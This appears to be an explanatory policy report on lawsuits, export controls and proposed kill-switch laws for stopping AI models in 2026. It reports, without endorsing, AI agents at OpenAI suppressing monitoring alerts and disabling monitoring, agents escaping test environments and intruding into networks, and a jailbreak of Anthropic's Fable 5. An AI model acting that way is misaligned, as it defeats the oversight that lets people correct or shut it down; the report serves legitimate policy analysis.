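A trial can take years, so plaintiffs often ask for a temporary injunction first. A California judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether waiting for the trial would do more harm than the injunction. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so and must then normally hold a hearing within 15 days. Federal courts use a similar test that also considers the public interest.

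Four sets of lawsuits now ask courts to restrict AI development.

| Who sued | When | Whom they sued | Main restriction they want | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June, with a request for a temporary injunction on 28 September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | Request still pending |
| Eight other states | October | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No ruling reported |
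| Four nonprofits | 12 November | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | No model more capable than each company's best current one | No ruling reported |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI | Court-ordered changes to its business practices | No ruling reported |

Florida's case is the best indication so far of how quickly a government can get a court to order a stop. The state's request had been pending for at least 45 days when Hindustan Times published *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The original suit was also delayed when OpenAI tried to move it to federal court and a judge sent it back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*.

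When Florida requested an injunction that would have required an independent third party to approve new development, OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models. The court had not ruled when OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after the filing, so the company made that decision alone.

California's suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms a community or many people. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its evidence includes OpenAI's own report in October, noted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face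 Hack* (2026), that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The penalties may matter less than the injunction. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, penalties of $2,500 per violation would total $200,000 for each defendant. The court could count many more violations, for instance one for each misled customer. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

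OpenAI's best argument against an urgent order may be that it has already changed its practices. A judge has less reason to intervene quickly if the dangerous conduct has stopped. California can answer that OpenAI could later weaken its new safeguards, and that outsiders have not verified all its fixes.

The nonprofits want a broader order, but their case is harder to win. When a California official seeks to enforce a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, courts presume that waiting would harm the public more than the order would harm the company. Private groups do not get this presumption, and to use the unfair competition law, they must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

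They do have the companies' own warnings as evidence. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that their complaint cites a 10 November filing in which Anthropic acknowledged that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements help show how severe the harm could be. However, courts usually want evidence that serious harm is imminent before they grant a temporary injunction, and a warning about what future models might do may not be enough.

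A freeze would also be hard to define. A new model might be better at writing code but worse at answering medical questions, and the judge would have to decide whether it was more capable overall. The order could block a safer replacement for a model already in use. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out that existing products would stay available. The freeze would therefore do nothing about an incident involving one of them.

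An appeal can delay a court-ordered stop. In California, an order that forbids something normally stays in force while the company appeals, but an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires the company to take action. A ban on training new models would probably stay in force during an appeal. An order to withdraw a model already in use is less certain to do so, because the company could argue that the order requires action, and the model might then keep running for months.

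### The United Kingdom

No British law is designed to let ministers withdraw a deployed AI model. The government's AI Security Institute can test models if developers agree, but it cannot restrict them. It tested Mythos when EU officials could not. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services that break the Online Safety Act up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue and can ask a court to make internet providers or app stores block them. These powers cover some chatbots, but they are aimed at illegal content and harm to children, so they would rarely help against an AI agent that attacks a network. In a severe emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which might apply to servers in the UK. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days, and no government has used this power.

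### China

Chinese regulators have more direct power over deployed models. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, they can order a company to suspend a public service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The rules cover a wide range of content, including material that endangers national security, which gives officials broad discretion. Officials can also have Chinese network operators block a foreign service that breaks the rules. A company can ask for an administrative review or sue, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. The rules exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so regulators could not use this power to stop an internal test like OpenAI's.

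### Orders from a country without the developer or the servers

A government can claim authority over a foreign company without having physical access to its servers. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. If an American developer ignored an order to withdraw its model, the Commission could fine the company, but European officials could not enter a data centre in Texas and switch off the servers.

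The company's business in the country gives the government most of its leverage. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users in 2023, so it obeyed the Italian regulator's order and made the changes needed to return. In January 2025 the same regulator ordered restrictions on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, after the companies behind it said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. A small country may have even less influence over a developer that earns little there.

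Even full compliance with an order may protect only part of the public. A company can block users in one country while the model keeps running elsewhere, and people can often get around the block by disguising their location. US states have a similar problem. The Florida law behind the state's request provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI develops its models elsewhere.

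Blocking local users' access to a model does not stop it from attacking from abroad. When OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government could have closed the portal or blocked the connections if it had known about the intrusion. To stop the agents themselves, it would have needed help from OpenAI or from a government with power over the company or its servers.

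## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline

The US government could easily enforce an order against Anthropic because the company and its staff are based in the US and could switch Fable 5 off within hours. But the government had no law about dangerous AI models, so it used export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had used them to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

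### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to everyone with stronger safeguards to block dangerous requests. It warned at launch that people would probably find some ways around those safeguards, known as jailbreaks.

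Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the Fable 5 release several times and that they did not object. But relations were already poor. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses, and it had given about 50 organisations access to an earlier Mythos model beyond the 111 that the administration had approved. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

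Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak and told Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about other companies' models. At least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

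*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published in Politico, reconstructs the next day. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met on Friday morning, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials said he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

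At 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat", according to a company source quoted by Axios. Amodei spoke to senior officials three times that day. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official cited in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

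The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline had passed. The deadline therefore seems to have applied to the telephone demand, while the order took effect immediately. Customers had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### How a limit on foreign users became a shutdown

The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets his department tell one company in private that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The shutdown followed from the letter in five steps:

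1. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad or to provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A French student in Boston would count as a customer in France.
3. The Commerce Department treated access to the models as a release of technology, even for someone who only typed questions and read the answers.
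4. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed those in the United States.
5. Any answer to an unidentified user could therefore break the order, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. The company could apply for permission, but The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that this meant an "individually-validated license", which is poorly suited to a service with hundreds of millions of users. It is unclear whether Lutnick expected a total shutdown, but that was the result officials had demanded by telephone that afternoon.

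The order was quick partly because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reported that ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval.

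### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

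Using a model over the internet may not count as an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and all three opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that authority.

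According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government may reply that access amounts to a release because it lets rivals copy the model's abilities. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that risk of copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the risk of distillation may not make sharing a chatbot's answers one either.

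The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick cited. He named a risk from foreign military intelligence but restricted every foreign national, including those from allied countries. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. A company under a similar order would face the same legal uncertainty, and would probably obey before challenging it because of the penalties.

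### What each side said about the danger

The White House presented the order as a response to Anthropic's refusal to cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Cai and Haslett, officials had also checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

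In its statement that night, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company added that thousands of hours of testing before the launch, some of it by the US and British governments, had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

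On 30 June, Anthropic said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which its first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

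Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. On 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Atlantic Council later put the number at more than 100. Their support is good evidence that defenders routinely use AI for this kind of work, but weaker evidence about any threat the government had learned of through intelligence.

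Both sides could have been right about the demonstration and still disagreed about the danger. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced so far. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This suggests officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do if someone got further past its safeguards.

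The earlier calculation of when to stop a model can show why this matters. Suppose that attackers cause a harm H with probability p if Fable 5 stays online, and with probability q if it is withdrawn and they have to use other models. Stopping it at a cost of C is worthwhile when

(p − q)H > C

If H is $1 billion, C is $100 million, p is 12 percent and q is 11 percent (all invented figures), withdrawing the model prevents an expected $10 million of harm, which is less than the $100 million cost. If the jailbreak could be extended until p reached 40 percent, withdrawal would prevent an expected $290 million of harm, well above the cost. Anthropic's tests support the first case, but only for the jailbreak that Amazon reported.

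### What the public record cannot settle

Accounts differ on how Amazon's warning came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy happened to mention the jailbreak on a call about something else, while a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the company was answering a request for feedback. If the request came first, officials were already looking for weaknesses in Fable 5. Amazon would not discuss the details.

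The accounts also differ on how long officials tried to persuade Anthropic. One official told Axios they had spoken to the company for hours early on Friday, but the company's side puts the first request for Amodei at around noon. Even on that account, more than five hours passed before the order arrived, so officials could fairly say they had pressed the company for hours. Anthropic could still fairly complain that it had first heard of a national security threat that day.

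The biggest gap is in the evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence fits the suspicion, but he may have chosen that legal power only because it was the closest one available.

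On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and who would decide on restoring access (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

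Kessler answered little of this in his July testimony. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, was responsible for such assessments. He did not say what CAISI had found before the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency withdrawal, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

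The motive for the order is equally uncertain. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order was connected with the Pentagon dispute.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

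The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards, probably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter listed what the company had agreed to:

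- to detect security risks proactively
- to coordinate with the government on future models
- to report malicious activity
- to limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations

Anthropic also announced it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research.

The government thus got much more than a repair. Its 2 June executive order had made review before release voluntary, but Lutnick now wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) concluded that the export controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight. The two sides negotiated in private. It is unclear whether Anthropic's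 commitments are legally binding, but the threat of another letter may be enough to enforce them.

### Who held the decision at each stage

The table below applies the ladder of government involvement to the case. The entries for real authority are judgments based on the published accounts.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Rung | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the models after testing with officials | 2: consultation | Anthropic | Anthropic |
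| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak | 1: notice, though not from the developer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials demand a withdrawal within 90 minutes | 2: consultation, in the form of an ultimatum | Anthropic | Anthropic, under heavy pressure |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The order arrives | 4: a binding order, for foreign nationals | Commerce Department for foreign nationals, Anthropic for everyone else | Commerce Department on whether to act, Anthropic on what was feasible |
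| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic cuts off all users | 4, with a wider effect than the order required | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 26 June | Trusted partners regain Mythos 5 | 3: consent | Commerce Department | Shared, since only Anthropic could improve the safeguards |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | 2: consultation, with new commitments | Anthropic, apart from limits on Mythos 5 | Anthropic, under the threat of another order |

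A licence requirement resembles the third rung, because the company can propose an export and the government can refuse. This requirement belongs on the fourth because Anthropic had already decided to keep the model on sale and the government overrode that decision. Until 5:21 p.m., Anthropic could refuse to take the model offline. The Commerce Department's formal authority after that also depends on whether the order was lawful, and no court is known to have ruled on that.

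In Aghion and Tirole's model, a government that knew little about Fable 5 would have deferred to Amodei. Amazon had given the officials outside information, so they did not defer. If Amazon had told only Anthropic, the company would probably have handled the jailbreak by itself. A government can therefore gain real authority without employing many experts, if a developer's investors, customers and competitors will report what they find. Some of them may gain from a rival's trouble, which is a reason to check their reports before acting on them.

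Anthropic kept some authority under the order because it knew whether nationality checks were feasible, and officials had little chance of disproving its assessment in one evening. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the model would have stayed available to Americans under the same order.

### An incident or a dispute about risk

On the public evidence, this was a dispute about risk. Nobody has shown that anyone used the jailbreak in an attack, and Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm. If the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group was correct, this was a security incident, and the government had a much better reason to hurry.

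The case closely resembles the hypothetical in which a company refuses to suspend a model over a disputed way around its safeguards. Anthropic could have acted but refused, and it had a strong commercial interest in refusing because it had recently filed to go public. As in the hypothetical, neither the refusal nor the commercial interest proves there was a danger, and an independent assessment would have taken a few days. The government issued a binding order 4 hours and 21 minutes after its 1 p.m. demand.

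Officials say they let Anthropic choose between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models. But the deadline was 90 minutes and the new classifier took far longer to build, so withdrawal was the only practical option. Anthropic might have offered a temporary limit, such as sending all security-related requests to an older model, but no published account mentions either side proposing one.

Anthropic has since proposed a shared scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added capability and range of attacks. It might score high on ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix code is not an obscure technique. A common scale would have given Amodei and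 Bessent specific scores to debate, but they could still have disagreed on how much weight each score deserved.

The shutdown affected people whose governments had no say in it. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. They had had access to the model for only three days, though, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The threat to use export controls again

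Speaking to The Information in October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, where he handles relations with the companies and how they report incidents. He said that the government had imposed the June controls within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model, and that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". He added that the government had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

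His account fits the known times only if he was counting from a refusal after about 3:20 p.m., well after the 90-minute deadline. More importantly, he presented the order as a consequence of refusing to cooperate. A company that expects the same treatment may withdraw a model as soon as officials ask, even if it has good evidence that the model is safe. The government would then control the decision without issuing an order that a court could review. Kessler similarly told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

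Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Investors may also hesitate to share information, because Amazon's report to officials led to the withdrawal of a product in which it had a large financial stake.

The day after Michael's interview appeared, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), which argues that the government's growing power to sanction AI companies faces "few clear limits" and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Export control law does set some limits, and a company can sue. But Lutnick did not explain in his letter what made Fable 5 too dangerous, and Michael did not define "a real issue". The government may need to keep its evidence secret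 to protect intelligence sources, but it could still publish the level of danger at which it would order a model offline.

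## Proposed laws for an emergency shutdown order

Three American proposals would define when officials may order a model offline: the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress; the recommendations California's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November 2026; and the reforms an Atlantic Council article proposed after the Fable 5 order. They differ most on whether harm must occur before officials can issue an order and on how an order ends.

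### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only large commercial developers. Training the system must have used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude every new model. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the June order arrived and had earned nothing in 2025. A court would probably count revenue from all of a company's large models, and the Department of Homeland Security could settle the question in the rules the bill requires within 90 days of enactment.

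Under those rules, a company would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely, but it would not have to test these abilities. The bill also excuses a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A developer could therefore learn during an emergency that its shutdown controls do not work, fix them three weeks later, and argue that it had not broken the rules.

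The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary must first determine that one of four kinds of incident has occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
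- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions

Only one of the four items on the list requires deaths or damage, so the list is much broader than the one in California's SB 53. Loss of control is especially broad. A coding agent that edits its own permissions to finish a task sooner has arguably changed its safety restrictions without authorisation, and that could happen often. The main limit on the Secretary would then be that an order must be proportionate.

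The list also covers only incidents that have already occurred, although the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". If testers found that a model on sale could help people design a pathogen, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident before using the power. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to respond to a "credible risk" of an incident in steps, from throttling to shutdown, but this provision gives officials no power to order those steps.

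A company that asks for reconsideration must get an answer within five days, and no answer by then counts as a refusal. The company has 60 days from the date of the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The order has no end date.

The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day, the fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. A company that earns $60 billion a year (an invented figure), or about $164 million a day, would lose 12 percent of its revenue and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The Secretary can impose the fine only after notice and a hearing. The bill also lets the Attorney General sue, which is a stronger threat to a rich company because executives who disobey a judge risk being held in contempt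 of court.

### California's recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch for AI models. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments, he asked state agencies how to require one, CalMatters reported. The four outside experts who advised on the resulting report included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office.

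Under the recommendations, each developer would prepare a containment plan with the cloud companies that run its models. Independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. These tests would fill the largest gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, since a company could not simply claim to have a working switch.

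The state could order a halt if a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of escaping human control, and its developer could not or would not act. Full shutdown would be a last resort. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Cal OES, the state's emergency agency, would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

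The amount of proof the state would need is less certain. UA.News gives the standard as "compelling evidence", but it was relaying a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, and the recommendation may set a lower standard. Officials could act on a single worrying test if they needed only a credible reason to fear a catastrophe, but might have to wait for a second if they needed compelling evidence.

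*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. California could therefore restrict work that never leaves the laboratory, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not appear to cover.

The recommendations are not binding until the legislature enacts them. Legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them.

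### The Atlantic Council's reforms

The Atlantic Council article focuses on limiting the power that the US government has already used. Officials would have to send their written finding of broad, ongoing harm to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. US law on sanctions and foreign investment already requires similar findings and notices.

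Under these rules, Congress would have received the reasons for the Fable 5 order by 14 June. Four members of the House were still asking for them on 18 June. The expiry date would have made no difference, because the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

If renewing a shutdown order required new evidence, a dangerous model could return to the market. A company might leave the flaw unrepaired for a month, and officials might have nothing new to report even though the danger was unchanged. It would be better to require officials to show that the danger still exists.

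The table compares the clauses of the three proposals.

| Clause | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Atlantic Council's reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials | The Commerce Department's export control agency (BIS), on a written finding by its AI testing centre (CAISI) |
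| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | Broad, ongoing harm |
| Standard of proof | None specified | "Compelling evidence" in one account, possibly lower | A written finding, with no level of proof specified |
| What the company must have tried first | Nothing | Containing the model itself | Nothing |
| Review | By the Secretary and a federal appeals court; asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order | By a court, which may suspend the order | Through an appeal process that the Commerce Department would publish |
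| Expiry | None | When the imminent danger passes | After 30 days, unless officials renew the order |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | None reported | None proposed |
| Status in late November 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Awaiting legislation | A proposal only |

### The triggers applied to 2026

None of the three proposals would clearly have authorised the Fable 5 order. Nobody has shown that the jailbreak caused any harm, so there was no broad, ongoing harm and probably no incident of the kind that the AI Kill Switch Act requires. California's trigger comes closest, because Anthropic refused to act. But the state would still have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the federal government has published none.

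The Hugging Face attack also fits the AI Kill Switch Act poorly, even though it helped prompt the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing and models that a company keeps to itself. The government could argue that the test stopped counting as one once the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI would have a reasonable defence. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

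### Other bills in Congress

Several other federal proposals would let officials stop AI development or keep a model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt. A draft from Senate negotiators would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

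Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most restrictive bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The government could also make companies that broke the ban hand over their technology to be destroyed. The bill would prevent dangerous models rather than set rules for handling an incident, but the department's inspectors would have full access to each company's systems, which would help during an incident.

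| Bill | Sponsors | Power to stop a model or its development | Known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict development | Introduced in July; Trahan outlined changes on 19 November |
| Senate draft | Senate negotiators | Federal government may block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban, pause in development, and federal approval before release | Unveiled on 23 September |
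| AI Emergency Button Act | Tom Kean Jr. in the House | Aims to keep people in control of complex AI systems | Introduced on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | None; sets standards for finding and controlling AI agents | Introduced on 15 September |

The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

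Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January, because otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. He argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that closed-weight models, whose developers keep the model files private, were already hacking other companies. Lieu will be in a stronger position in January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House and his party takes control of both chambers.

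President Trump could still veto the bill, and in September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in AI legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

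### Court review before or after the order

Companies would prefer a judge to approve an order before it takes effect, because a mistaken shutdown can drive away customers whom a ruling two months later would not bring back. But courts are slow, as Florida's long wait for a ruling against OpenAI shows.

The choice depends on which mistake costs more while the court deliberates. Suppose that an order is justified with probability p. If it is justified, each day's delay does a net harm h. If it is not, each day offline costs c. A court that takes d days to decide makes the expected cost of waiting phd, and the expected cost of stopping first (1 − p)cd. Stopping first is better when

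p > c / (c + h)

If h is $50 million a day and c is $10 million (both invented), officials should act first once the chance that they are right exceeds about 17 percent. If hospitals depend on the model and c rises to $200 million, the threshold rises to 80 percent. The length of the case, d, cancels out, so a slow court raises the cost of both mistakes but doesn't change the threshold.

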